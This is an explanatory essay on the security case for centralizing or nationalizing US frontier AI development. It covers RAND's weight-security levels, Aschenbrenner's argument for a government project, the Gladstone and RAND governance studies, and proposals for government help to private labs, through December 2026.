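# Security arguments for centralizing or nationalizing frontier AI development

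## The assets, the attackers and the forms of government control

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of building them. In the United States, private companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do that work. Since 2024, a prominent argument has been that these companies cannot protect their best models and methods from foreign intelligence services, especially China's, and that the work must therefore move into a government project or classified facilities. Some people think private companies can defend against foreign states if the government helps them. Others think state control of frontier AI is the greater danger, regardless of its effect on security.

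### Weights and know-how

A thief at a frontier company could go after two different things. One is the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and can be copied as a file. Much of the vocabulary of this debate comes from a report on protecting weights by RAND (2024), an American research organization. It cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who takes the weights avoids that expense, as well as the data gathering and research behind the model. The thief still needs computers to run the model, and RAND put the cost of running it at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The thief also needs the architecture, the structure that engineers fix before training, but may be able to infer it from the weights. The company's monitoring and usage limits do not apply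 to the stolen copy.

The other asset is algorithmic secrets, the unpublished methods and know-how for building models, which are held in code, documents and people's heads. A rival who gets them still has to pay for chips and data, but learns how to build the next model as well as the current one. Stolen methods can therefore stay useful long after stolen weights have gone out of date.

Model weights and architectures need different protection, most obviously because they differ in size. Frontier weights run to terabytes. If the weight file is two terabytes and the only link out of the building is capped at one megabyte per second, copying it takes about 23 days, which gives the guards a fair chance of noticing. A thirty-kilobyte text file describing the architecture goes through the same link in 0.03 seconds. The two also differ in how many people need access. RAND points out that most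 uses of a model do not require anyone to read the whole weight file, so a company can put the file behind an interface that answers queries and resists copying. Researchers and engineers do need to know the architecture, many of them in detail, and they can remember it after leaving the building.

Physical security doesn't stop researchers from revealing a lab's methods in conversation. A company can limit who knows what, vet the people it tells, and bind them by contract, but each of these measures makes it harder for researchers to work together. RAND's report covers only weights, partly because they are easier to protect. Its security levels include measures for networks and staff, but they rate how well the weights are protected, so a lab could in principle reach the highest level and still lose its methods this way.

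### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies to develop its security scale. It listed 38 ways to get at model weights, from exploiting unpatched software to bribery and armed break-ins. It then sorted attackers into five classes by their resources and defined a security level to match each class.

| Level | Attacker it is meant to stop | Who that includes |
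|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Hobbyist hackers; untargeted mass attacks |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Skilled individual hackers; capable groups on low-priority jobs |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Leading criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading cyber institutions | State-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies, in operations the top nations can run more than 100 times a year |
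| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | The handful of operations that such a state puts first |

Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it. Systems at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" their attackers, but the definition of SL5 requires only that someone could plausibly claim this. SL5 therefore corresponds only roughly to state-proof security, which would probably defeat a top-priority theft attempt by a leading state. RAND wrote in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and that doing so would likely take help from the national security community.

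The scale is fairly reliable at its lower levels, since the experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2. They disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold against every attacker, and others thought no system would ever seriously hinder a leading state's top-priority operation. Nobody has tested SL4 and SL5 in practice, so they are best read as a pooled judgment by informed people who disagreed with each other.

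An insider is a person with legitimate access who steals, leaks or helps a thief. RAND first counts insiders among the attackers at SL3, beside criminal gangs, which can mislead because states also recruit insiders. An intelligence service that cannot break the software may instead bribe or extort staff, or get an agent hired, all of which are on RAND's list of attack methods.

### The vocabulary of classified work

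One SL5 requirement is protection equivalent to what the US government demands for its most sensitive secrets, so discussions of SL5 use terms from classified work. A security clearance is official permission to see classified information, granted after a background investigation. A SCIF (sensitive compartmented information facility) is a room or building approved for the most sensitive classified work. Compartmentation means splitting secrets so that each person sees only what the task requires. For example, an engineer who speeds up the chips might never learn how colleagues chose the training data. An air gap is the physical separation of a computer system from outside networks. It makes theft harder but not impossible, and RAND lists digital access to air-gapped networks among the methods of attack. The attack surface is everything a thief could use to get in, including people, machines,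 software and buildings.

None of these arrangements requires state ownership. Lockheed Martin, for example, is a private-sector company whose cleared employees work in SCIFs.

### How many projects, and who owns them

Discussions of a "Manhattan Project for AI" tend to conflate how many frontier projects a country has with who owns them, though either can change without the other. Centralization means merging several frontier efforts into one, whoever owns it. Nationalization means the government owns or directly commands frontier development.

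Centralizing frontier AI development and nationalizing it are separate changes, and either can happen without the other. The United States has several frontier projects, all private, and mergers could reduce them to one that is still private. A government could also own several labs and let them compete, as the United States has done in nuclear weapons design, where the federally owned laboratories Los Alamos and Livermore have been rivals since the 1950s. The Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, combined state ownership with central direction, and that may be why people who invoke it so often assume the two go together. Even then, the University of California ran Los Alamos under contract. Here, "government project" means a single frontier effort run by or for the state, including one staffed by private contractors.

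Some security arguments support centralizing AI development, while others support government involvement. One argument is that a single site presents a smaller attack surface than five, which would apply to a private monopoly as much as to a federal laboratory. Another is that the government can vet staff and call on counterintelligence officers, but several competing labs could use those services at once. A case for a single government project has to justify both centralization and government control.

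### From accords to ownership

Most of what the US government did in 2025 and 2026 falls between leaving AI to the free market and taking it over. Soft nationalization is the usual name for increasing government control through contracts, rules, equity or vetoes without taking ownership. The forms of control below are listed roughly from weakest to strongest.

On September 29, 2026, heads of leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House, promising to police themselves. President Trump called it "morally binding", according to AFP's *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026). A company that breaks such an accord faces embarrassment and perhaps a less friendly reception in Washington. The government can also make requests of individual companies. In June it asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners, and OpenAI complied. CNA's *US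 lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as disliking "the idea of the government picking the customers."

**Security mandates.** In its purest form, a security mandate would legally require companies to guard their weights to a stated level. The nearest American example concerned access to models and had little to do with theft. On June 12, 2026, the government issued an export-control order covering Anthropic's two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Gold (2026), in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, reported that the order required the company to suspend all use by foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, and that Anthropic responded by switching both models off for customers. The government's stated reason was that a trusted partner had found a way around Fable's guardrails.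 Anthropic replied that the workaround was simple and that other companies' public models had similar weaknesses. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on June 30. The government had used an administrative order to keep a frontier lab from selling its best product for just under three weeks, without taking a stake in the company.

**Defense contracts.** As a customer, the government can set conditions, which for classified work include cleared staff and approved rooms. A contract can therefore directly raise a lab's security, at least in the part of the lab that does the contracted work. It also gives each side something to withhold. In early 2026, Anthropic and the Defense Department had a dispute over the terms on which the military could use the company's models. The technology site Futurism interpreted the dispute as a sign that the government had moved from asking the industry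 for what it wants to taking it.

**Equity stakes.** In August 2025 the government took 10 percent of the chipmaker Intel, an investment of $8.9 billion. *OpenAI in talks to give Trump administration a 5% stake* (Ziady, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI had held early talks about handing over 5 percent of the company, worth about $42.6 billion at its March valuation. Under the proposal, other AI companies would give similar stakes, and the shares would go into a vehicle modeled on Alaska's oil fund. The deal might require an act of Congress. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government* gives a range of 1 to 5 percent, describes the transfer as a donation, and adds that Anthropic was reportedly not in the talks. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed taking half of each leading AI company, with voting shares, board seats and the power to block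 corporate decisions.

A 5 percent holding would bring the public some income and give the government a modest say in the company, but it would not stop espionage. With Sanders's half share, the government's directors could force a company to spend more on security if they chose to.

**Compelled production.** The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to accept and prioritize orders he judges necessary for national defense. The Pentagon threatened to use it against Anthropic during their dispute. Such an order would secure the state's own supply of a model but would not necessarily keep it from foreigners, since the weights could stay on the same servers with the same security.

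In a **merged consortium run for the state**, companies would pool their researchers, chips and weights under government direction, while shareholders might keep their shares. This form is closest to what many advocates of a government project have in mind, but it has no American example so far. Altman said in March 2026 that he had long thought it might be better for a government project to build artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work). He added, in remarks quoted by Futurism, that this "doesn't seem super likely on the current trajectory."

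The United States has not taken outright ownership of a frontier lab, though calls for it to do so have grown louder. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, likens AI to a weapon of mass destruction that should not stay in the hands of oligarchs. His leading grounds are people's jobs, freedom and lives, rather than theft by foreign states. A government that nationalized the labs for his reasons might organize them quite differently from one that wanted to protect secrets.

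The ranking is rough because it orders the forms by how much formal power the state acquires, which can differ from how much a measure affects a company. The June export-control order, for example, affected Anthropic more in a day than a passive government shareholder would affect OpenAI in a decade.

In *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, Kalash (2026) argues that nationalization begins with equity stakes, subsidies, procurement, export controls and national-security vetoes, and is therefore already under way. He is right that governments seldom start with a seizure. But his list also includes public funds for Indian computing and Britain's treatment of data centers as critical infrastructure. A definition that broad does not separate supporting an industry from commanding it, which is the distinction that matters for security. His warning about conflicts of interest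 holds however nationalization is defined, because a state that owns part of an AI company, buys from it and regulates it may become reluctant to investigate it.

### Why the Genesis Mission is something else

In November 2025 Trump signed an order creating the Genesis Mission, a program led by the Department of Energy. The order calls for a national effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project", as quoted in Banyan Hill's investor newsletter *The Manhattan Project for AI Is Finally Here*. The newsletter's title is one example of how readily people took the comparison as a description of the program.

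The order sets up a platform for science. According to Diena.lt's *Trumpas steigia „Genesis Mission“, kad paspartintų DI grindžiamus mokslinius tyrimus*, the department is to join the country's supercomputers, federal scientific data and research facilities into one system, where scientists can train models for their fields and automate experiments. The department was to list 20 priority problems, in areas such as nuclear energy, biotechnology and semiconductors, and show within nine months that the platform could work on at least one of them. The order also asks for strict cybersecurity around sensitive research, but this security element protects the program's own work.

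After a year, the Genesis Mission is funded as one would expect of a science program, mostly by federal agencies. FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* reports more than $5 billion in commitments from around 15 agencies and $2.5 billion from industry in computing time, model access and similar contributions. About 70 organizations have joined its consortium. AI companies thus let the government use their models but keep the weights, the researchers and the decisions about what to train next. The 5 percent of OpenAI discussed in the summer would be worth more than five times everything agencies and companies have pledged to Genesis. By late November 2026, Congress had not passed the program's funding for the new fiscal year, and both chambers had rejected a White House request for $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office.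 Darío Gil, who directs the mission, told FedScoop that funding limits it.

Genesis currently gives the government no control over frontier AI development. It could someday matter to a government takeover, though, because it gives the Energy Department practice in running AI systems alongside private firms.

### Where things stood in December 2026

The main new body in Washington is the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on October 4, 2026 ("super intelligence" is his preferred term for AI). Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. The other leaders come from the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the government's personnel office. It is a coordinating group, and Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* says it will not be a research laboratory.

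The leaders of the Super Intelligence Force have 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on the role the federal government should play. According to Cybernews' *Trump announces "Super Intelligence Force" to ensure America dominates in AI*, they must also review how companies now report breaches, hacks and other incidents to the government, and recommend ways to strengthen the federal response "under existing authorities". That phrase suggests they will look for better ways to use the government's present powers. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reported that the 120 days began when the group adopted its charter on October 15. The group also commissioned a study from the president's science advisers on three subjects: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability".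 Emil Michael, the defense undersecretary, is to build a system for labs to give early warning of breaches. The group discussed no new laws or rules at the meeting.

The Justice Department announced its own task force on November 5. According to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*, the founding memorandum refers to safeguarding American leadership in AI "against compromise" and countering misuse by foreign states. The task force includes the FBI and the department's National Security Division. However, prosecutors mostly act after a theft, and an indictment does not recover copied files.

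On November 30 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, went considerably further, urging Congress to consider mandatory audits, evaluators stationed inside the labs, and a government power to block training runs or releases. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, dismissed the plan as regulatory capture, meaning rules that only large companies can afford. The Axios article reposted as Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026) reported that there had been no new laws and no real enforcement in the eleven weeks since Amodei's first such appeal, in September.

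At the start of December, the American frontier labs were still private and separate and operated under a voluntary accord, but the government had shown in June that it could intervene abruptly. None of the tasks listed in published accounts of the force's charter involves merging or buying the labs, though the question of the proper federal role is broad enough to include either. The force's report is due in mid-February 2027.

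## The case for a government project

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published a long series of essays called Situational Awareness, which brought the security argument for a government project to a wide audience. OpenAI had fired him, allegedly for leaking sensitive information, after he wrote an internal memo criticizing the company's security. The essays range well beyond theft, but the security argument in them can stand on its own. It has four premises and a conclusion:

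1. Frontier AI will decide military power.
2. Rival states will therefore make its theft a top priority.
3. No private company can withstand a theft attempt of that kind.
4. Only a government has the authority and know-how to withstand one.
5. Therefore frontier AI work must move into a government project.

### From military power to theft

The first premise is about superintelligence, or AI systems much smarter than people. Aschenbrenner expects it by 2030. He thinks AI models will first learn to do AI research, and a lab could then run millions of them at once and make a decade's progress in a year. He calls this the intelligence explosion. In his view, the first country to go through it would have weapons that made today's American arsenal obsolete, and a lead of a few months might decide a war. Someone who expects AI to change armies more gradually, as computers did, can agree that foreign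 spies want AI and still doubt that they will want it more than anything else.

If the first premise is true, the second is easy to believe, because stealing a model is much cheaper than building one. Aschenbrenner's worst scenario is that China steals the weights of a model that can do AI research just before the intelligence explosion begins. China could then start its own explosion, even if its labs had been far behind. He expects an espionage effort with billions of dollars, thousands of staff and perhaps special forces. In 2024 he did not think this effort had begun, because the Chinese leadership probably did not yet believe that such AI was coming. He thought this gave American labs some time to improve their security.

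Aschenbrenner considers protecting algorithmic secrets more urgent than protecting weights. He estimates that keeping them could be worth as much as having ten to a hundred times more computing power, and labs were already working out the key methods in 2024, years before they would have weights that mattered as much. His historical example is from 1940, when the physicist Enrico Fermi found that graphite would work as a moderator, the material that slows neutrons in a reactor, and reluctantly agreed not to publish. German physicists made a faulty measurement of graphite, had nothing to check it against, and turned to heavy water, a mistake that Aschenbrenner thinks doomed their bomb program. The example shows how valuable it can be to withhold one result, but it is weaker support for a government project, because Fermi kept quiet at the urging of a fellow physicist, Leo Szilard, about a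 year before the US government began its full-scale bomb effort.

### Why a company would fail

Aschenbrenner thinks private firms can keep secrets from ordinary economic spies. Quantitative trading firms do, even though an employee could give away a firm's whole advantage in an hour's conversation. He argues that AI labs could reach the same standard but were nowhere near it in 2024. Thousands of people had access to the most important methods, with hardly any background checks, and researchers talked about their work at San Francisco parties. But he argues that a company could not hold out if stealing its weights were the top priority of China's Ministry of State Security. He points out that even Microsoft had recently lost executives' emails to Russian hackers.

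To support the fourth premise, Aschenbrenner lists security capabilities that companies lack. The US government can vet employees intensively, threaten leakers with prison and guard data centers like military bases. It also has the National Security Agency (NSA), which knows how states attack computer systems because it does so itself. He admits that the government's security record is imperfect. His examples of successful hacks include the theft of 22 million security-clearance files from the US government.

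Aschenbrenner's argument includes only one estimate of the chance of theft, which he attributes to "a high-level security expert working in the field". The expert thought that even after a complete private crash program, China could probably still steal the weights if it made them its first priority. In the expert's view, reducing the probability to single digits would more or less require a government project.

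An anonymous estimate like this is weak evidence. Readers can't check the expert's track record or whether the expert would profit from a government project. They also don't know what period the probability covers, and a 5 percent annual risk compounds to about 40 percent over ten years. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed widely about top-priority state operations, so another expert might well have given Aschenbrenner a very different number. I would treat the estimate as evidence that at least one informed person held this view.

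The comparison also leaves out private labs with extensive government help, the closest alternative to a government project. The expert considered only a private crash program and a government project.

### What the project would look like

The chapter "IV. The Project" in *Situational Awareness* describes a core team of a few hundred researchers working at a secure location in a SCIF (a facility for handling classified information), under constant monitoring and with less freedom to leave. The leading labs would merge, more or less voluntarily, and Congress would spend trillions on chips and power. Aschenbrenner gives several reasons for the project, including that no chief executive should have sole command of a weapon like superintelligence, but he writes that security alone is "in some sense" sufficient to make it necessary.

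He thinks the project might be literal nationalization but need not be. The labs could instead work with the Pentagon as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do, perhaps through a joint venture of labs, cloud companies and the government. He notes that this would be an unusually private arrangement for a weapon of mass destruction, since the United States never lets a company possess an assembled nuclear weapon.

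Aschenbrenner's concession matters more than he suggests. Boeing and Lockheed are separate companies with private shareholders, and they compete for the same contracts. If a relationship with the government like theirs is secure enough, then security requires neither state ownership nor a merger. The joint venture he describes would merge the labs, but most of his reasons for merging them have little to do with theft. For example, he wants to pool the country's chips and talent, and to let the labs slow down together when safety requires it.

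### The Commission's recommendation

The idea gained official support on November 19, 2024, in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress*. All 12 members of the advisory body approved the report, whose first recommendation was a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach artificial general intelligence. The Commission wanted Congress to authorize multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data center companies, and the defense secretary to give AI supplies a "DX" rating, which puts an order ahead of all others at a supplier.

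The recommendation supports a large government program, but for a different reason from Aschenbrenner's. Its stated aim is to reach AGI before China, and it does not mention theft. It also does not call for state ownership. Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who proposed it, told Axios (2025) that "it has to be contract vehicles with AI companies" and that the Commission had left the method to the executive branch. He had also urged his colleagues to assume that China could surprise them at any time with its progress. That possibility is a reason to hurry, but also to expect less from secrecy, because a rival that is close behind through its own work has less to gain from stealing.

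### Gladstone's investigation

In April 2025 the firm Gladstone AI published *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), a much more detailed study of what a national project would need. It drew on a year of interviews with over 100 specialists, including special forces operators, intelligence professionals, lab researchers and executives, data center builders and constitutional lawyers. Harris and Harris also toured a working data center with former special forces operators, who looked for ways to attack it. One operator described a strike on the $2 billion facility that would cost under $20,000. The site's security lead thought repairs would take at least six months. Simple, cheap additions could have blocked the cheapest versions of the attack.

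Interviews like these are good for finding weaknesses, since one person who knows about a weakness can reveal it, but they are much less good for measuring how widespread the weaknesses are. The interviewees were not a representative sample, most are anonymous, and Gladstone redacted many technical details.

These limits affect the study's best-known claim, that all the American frontier labs are "almost certainly" penetrated by the Chinese Communist Party. The summary states this without qualification, but the chapter on personnel attributes it to one former defense official with extensive counterintelligence experience. Other interviews make the claim plausible. For instance, a former OpenAI researcher said that two flaws, left unaddressed for months, would together have let someone copy the company's most valuable weights undetected. This is evidence that a thief could have got in, but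 not that one did, let alone at every lab. Harris and Harris advise the government to assume that China already knows every American lab's algorithmic secrets, which is reasonable as a cautious planning assumption but should not be cited as a finding.

Harris and Harris warn that a government project could fail in several ways. Many data center components come from China, so a project that used existing suppliers could install Chinese surveillance devices in its own buildings. Teams that studied upgrading existing data centers to the necessary standard preliminarily concluded that it was impossible, which would mean building new ones. The project's energy use would be too large to hide, so China would know about it from the start and might speed up its own work or try sabotage. An attack that disabled the secure site would force the project to stop or move to a less secure one, where theft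 would be easier. The project might also lose control of its own AI, or leave too much power with the few people in charge.

Most of the energy, defense and national security specialists Harris and Harris asked, including some inside the government, doubted that the government could run the project well from day to day. Harris and Harris would therefore limit the responsible department, probably Energy, to high-level supervision and close monitoring of security, AI control and the chain of command. The labs would do the technical work in a public-private partnership.

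Private money would remain essential. The largest cloud companies expected to spend $300 billion on infrastructure in 2025, almost a fifth of the federal government's discretionary budget. To keep investors funding it, the project could sell access to some of its models and pass on the profits, provided it could do so securely. It would then share the private labs' problem of serving a model to customers without giving thieves a way to reach it.

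### Does the conclusion follow?

If the first four premises are true, frontier AI needs the government's authority and know-how. The conclusion follows only if the government also cannot provide enough of either to companies that stay private and separate. Aschenbrenner does not establish this. Just before he calls security sufficient grounds for the project, he writes that protecting the work will require "extensive cooperation from the US intelligence community", and independent companies can cooperate with intelligence agencies.

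Most of the powers he lists do not require government ownership. Cleared staff at companies such as Lockheed can already go to prison for leaking. The NSA can test a private lab's defenses, and Harris and Harris want it to work directly with every frontier lab whether or not there is a national project.

Companies may lack the motive to accept such help. One former OpenAI researcher told Gladstone he suspected the company had calculated that bad security would bring a minor penalty at most, while good security might make it lose the race. He stressed that this was a guess. If he is right, a law with serious penalties for every lab would change the calculation without a merger. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, similarly suggests that Congress require companies to fix their security before they train more powerful models. He thinks China may well be stealing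 American weights already.

The missing premise could still be true. Labs make money by running their models for customers over the internet, but Aschenbrenner wants the computers that do this to have the same protection as those used for training, including an air gap. A company that complied might lose its business. The state would then have to pay for the work, and would probably want to direct it. Gladstone's interviewees also insisted that defense alone would fail and the project must carry out offensive operations against the spies. A company cannot lawfully do that, although an intelligence agency could do it on a private lab's behalf.

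### The forecast so far

Aschenbrenner says his main claim is a prediction that the government will take charge, whether or not anyone thinks it should. He expected the mood in Washington to turn somber around 2026 or 2027, and the project to be under way by "late 26/27/28". As of December 2026, that period has only just begun, so the forecast has not failed.

He was broadly right that national security officials would become more involved. The intelligence director chairs the Super Intelligence Force, which also includes the vice president and the defense secretary, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Its charter reportedly proposes examining whether the law should require labs to tell the government about security breaches.

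There is much less sign of the project itself. The frontier labs have not merged, and their core researchers have not moved to a secret site. Aschenbrenner expected Congress to provide trillions of dollars for one effort, whereas the Genesis Mission is spreading a few billion across 278 projects (Stan, 2026, *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*). Anthropic went public in November (Zvi, *AI #195*), so any future takeover would have to deal with a new set of shareholders. When the Justice Department announced its task force that month, Attorney General Todd Blanche said development would "continue to be powered by American innovators" (Novak, *DOJ Launches ‘Super Intelligence’ Task Force Because Apparently We’re Still Doing This*).

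Aschenbrenner also predicted that key breakthroughs would leak to China within 12 to 24 months, a period that ended in June 2026. Outsiders cannot easily check this, since neither the thief nor the victim has much reason to publicize a theft. He thought the discovery of Chinese infiltration would probably help trigger the government project.

The government may take over AI development for reasons other than security. The R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (Adam Thierer, 2026) lists safety, job protection and wealth-sharing alongside security as common arguments for government control. Ackerman (2026), in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, wants to seize the companies and send their owners away with "$20 and bus fare". He complains partly that the industry is embedding itself in the "Security State", so he would probably not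 welcome a project run by intelligence agencies.

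## The case for securing private labs with government help

Many people accept most of Aschenbrenner's premises, including that a company cannot hold off a leading state by itself, but reject his conclusion. They want the government to supply the protection companies lack, or to order companies to build it, while the labs stay privately owned and keep competing. A 2025 article in War on the Rocks likens frontier labs to private nuclear facilities and calls asking companies to face a determined state "a recipe for failure", but says a full Manhattan-style program may be unnecessary. OpenAI's *A Blueprint for a Federal Framework* also says that the federal government has capabilities no company can replicate, including access to classified intelligence.

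### Why companies spend too little on security

When a foreign state steals a model, the lab loses some of its commercial advantage, but the country loses part of its military and economic lead. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo's proposal for the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, gives an extreme case. A foreign state could hide a backdoor in an American model for use in a future war without affecting the company's peacetime profits.

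To use invented figures, suppose a $3 billion security program would cut the chance of a theft from 60 percent to 10 percent, and a theft would cost the lab $4 billion and everyone else $50 billion. On average, the program would save the lab only $2 billion, so a board considering only the lab's interest would reject it, even though it would save the country as a whole an average of $27 billion.

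Competition discourages labs from paying for the strongest security. In a February 2024 talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Jeffrey Ladish, who worked on security at Anthropic until 2022, guessed that SL5 would take about a third of an AI company's budget. He said he had no well-calibrated estimate. A lab that spent close to that much would fall behind rivals that didn't. Ladish thought market incentives might bring labs to SL3, and perhaps some to SL4, but not to SL5.

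Strong security at one lab also does little to protect the country if its rivals have similar models and weaker security, since a thief can steal from one of them instead. A rule that binds every lab deals with both problems domestically, although it does nothing to slow Chinese competitors.

The labs have reasons to protect their most valuable property, and several have published security plans, but Nevo found these plans weak. At the time, Google DeepMind planned only SL2 security for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties, and OpenAI had not committed to any concrete security benchmark for comparable models. Labs may do more than they promise.

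### Binding standards

*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a RAND study, examines how the United States makes companies in other industries invest in security. It compares seven sets of rules, covering nuclear reactors, chemical plants, the electric grid, health records, payment cards and two kinds of defense contractor. It also draws on interviews with people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity.

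The clearest lesson from other industries is that regulators have to check whether companies follow security rules. The Defense Department let contractors certify their own cybersecurity until a 2019 audit found that some lacked even multifactor authentication (proof of identity beyond a password). Health regulators found similar lapses when they started auditing. Regulators also need enough staff and up-to-date rules. Health regulators lost 30 percent of their investigators between 2010 and 2023, while breaches rose. The Department of Homeland Security went more than a decade without updating its cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants, and the law behind those rules expired in 2023.

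This evidence is mostly about whether companies follow rules. Mitch and colleagues found too little public data to say which rules produce the best security, and a company can pass an audit and still lose its secrets to a capable spy.

They sketch four designs for AI:

| Design | Who must comply | Security it aims for | Consequence of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | Developers of high-risk models, with stricter rules for larger training runs | Roughly SL3 to SL4 for the riskiest models | Fines, suspended operations, public naming |
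| Authorization for federal use | Labs that sell to federal agencies | Up to SL5 for models that handle Secret or Top Secret data | Loss of federal business |
| Industry certification | Labs that join a consortium | Whatever members agree to, probably less strict | Loss of certification, public naming |
| Voluntary cooperation | No one | Improvements in selected areas | None |

Mitch and colleagues say that strict government standards may be necessary if officials believe frontier AI could cause a catastrophe, but that lighter arrangements may be enough if the danger is more moderate.

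The mandatory design would need an act of Congress. A regulator in the Commerce Department would inspect labs, have government hackers test them, and require them to report serious breaches within 72 hours. Fines for the worst failures would start at $10 million, with perhaps $5 million more for each day the problem continued, but the study suggests capping the total at perhaps 2 percent of annual revenue. If Ladish's guess about the cost of SL5 is even roughly right, the fine would be much cheaper for a lab than the security. The regulator could also halt training, and that power would matter far more than the fines.

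Even this design does not require SL5, the level meant to stop the top-priority operations that worry Aschenbrenner. The study rates the design as able to defend against nation-states, but its standards aim at SL3 and SL4. Only the design for federal suppliers includes SL5, and a lab can avoid that design by turning down the most sensitive government work.

A mandate also needs a written standard. *What Should Be Done*, an essay from June 2026, argues that a supposedly voluntary federal testing program had turned into a licensing system whose requirements nobody knew, including the administration. That dispute was about releasing models, but a security mandate could have the same problem. Version 0.1 of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, developed with frontier labs and government partners, is a first attempt at a standard. It builds on an existing federal catalog of security controls and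 marks where companies may need the government.

### What the government could supply

Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 report on securing AI model weights, wants the government to develop SL5 before anyone decides whether to require it. He proposes a national sprint of two to three years, coordinated from the White House, covering software, hardware, personnel, facilities and shared security operations. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, would develop tools for rewriting insecure code. Other agencies would help chipmakers use anti-tamper technology, some of which the government has so far kept to itself.

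For facilities, the sprint would begin with a feasibility study, followed by a small pilot site for inference (running finished models) and then full-scale data centers costing tens of billions of dollars. Nevo calls the goal "optionality", meaning the country could raise its security quickly if a model turned out to need it. *Radical Optionality* presents a broader version of this idea as an alternative to Aschenbrenner's project. Under its proposal, taxpayers would fund strong regulatory institutions with flexible powers, at negligible cost to companies.

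Public funding fixes only part of the incentive problem. Once the tools exist, a lab still has to install them and accept the delays they cause. Nevo leaves open whether the government would require this, pay for it or leave it to the companies. Companies left to decide for themselves would face the same competitive pressure as before.

More recent proposals are smaller. In *After Mythos* (2026), Rosen and Covino recommend standards for high-security data centers, a small pilot for secure inference, and at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department office that tests frontier models. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* puts that office's budget at $15 million and calls that inadequate even for vetting models before release.

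The government could share threat intelligence with private labs now. An intelligence agency may know that a foreign service has started targeting a particular lab when the lab does not. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* proposes classified briefings for developers and an industry center for exchanging warnings. It adds that officials need to learn what the labs' unreleased models can do, since otherwise Chinese hackers might know more about them than the U.S. government does.

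Such sharing often disappoints. Interviewees told Mitch and colleagues that government warnings were sometimes irrelevant or impossible to act on, and that too many agencies were involved. One wanted fewer technical alerts, which companies can often get elsewhere, and more help judging how serious the threat was. CSET's *Beyond Corporate Promises* points out that some of the best intelligence may also be too sensitive to share because it would reveal its source. Agencies can remove the source and share only the warning, or they can clear a few employees to read the intelligence, though those employees cannot pass it on freely to colleagues.

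**Government red teams**, which attack a system with its owner's permission, would test labs' security better than any service the labs can buy. Ladish relies heavily on this point in arguing for government involvement. He thinks the best defensive engineers work at technology companies and the best attackers work for states, so a lab cannot know whether it would withstand an attack by a state until state hackers have tried to break in. Nevo proposes quarterly exercises led by the NSA, Cyber Command and the CIA, using undisclosed software flaws, physical break-ins and real employees' passwords.

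Government teams can also spend longer on a test. One federal team spent eight months testing a single civilian agency, whereas commercial tests usually last two or three months. But government teams are short of staff, and the agency that ran the eight-month test lost red-team personnel in early 2025. Labs may hesitate to invite these teams in if their findings go to a regulator that can issue fines. Mitch and colleagues suggest starting with exercises in which attackers and defenders work together openly.

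Vetting could help against insiders. The government could give researchers in sensitive jobs full clearance investigations even if they have no federal contract, although only US citizens would qualify. A lighter check could include foreign nationals but would need new legal authority. The simplest option is for labs to submit names to the government and get back a pass or fail. When chemical plants did this, the government found at least ten people with suspected terrorist links who had sought access. Such a check catches people already in a database, but it would miss a researcher whom a foreign intelligence service has not yet approached.

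### Contractors and government-owned laboratories

Private companies have handled state secrets for decades under the National Industrial Security Program, which sets detailed rules for contractors that hold classified information. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency oversees these contractors and can end a company's classified work by withdrawing its facility clearance. Spies have still stolen plans for the F-35 fighter from its contractors.

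A frontier lab would not currently fit this program. The government can generally classify only information that it owns, controls or has had someone produce for it, so it normally could not classify a model that a lab trained with its own money. The lab would need a contract that brought the model under government control, or Congress would have to change the law. An agency or a cleared contractor would have to sponsor the lab for a facility clearance. The lab's senior managers would need personal clearances, and the lab would have to prevent foreign investors from influencing the classified work. Researchers on that work would also need clearances, and they would have to work in approved rooms on computers cut off from the company's ordinary network.

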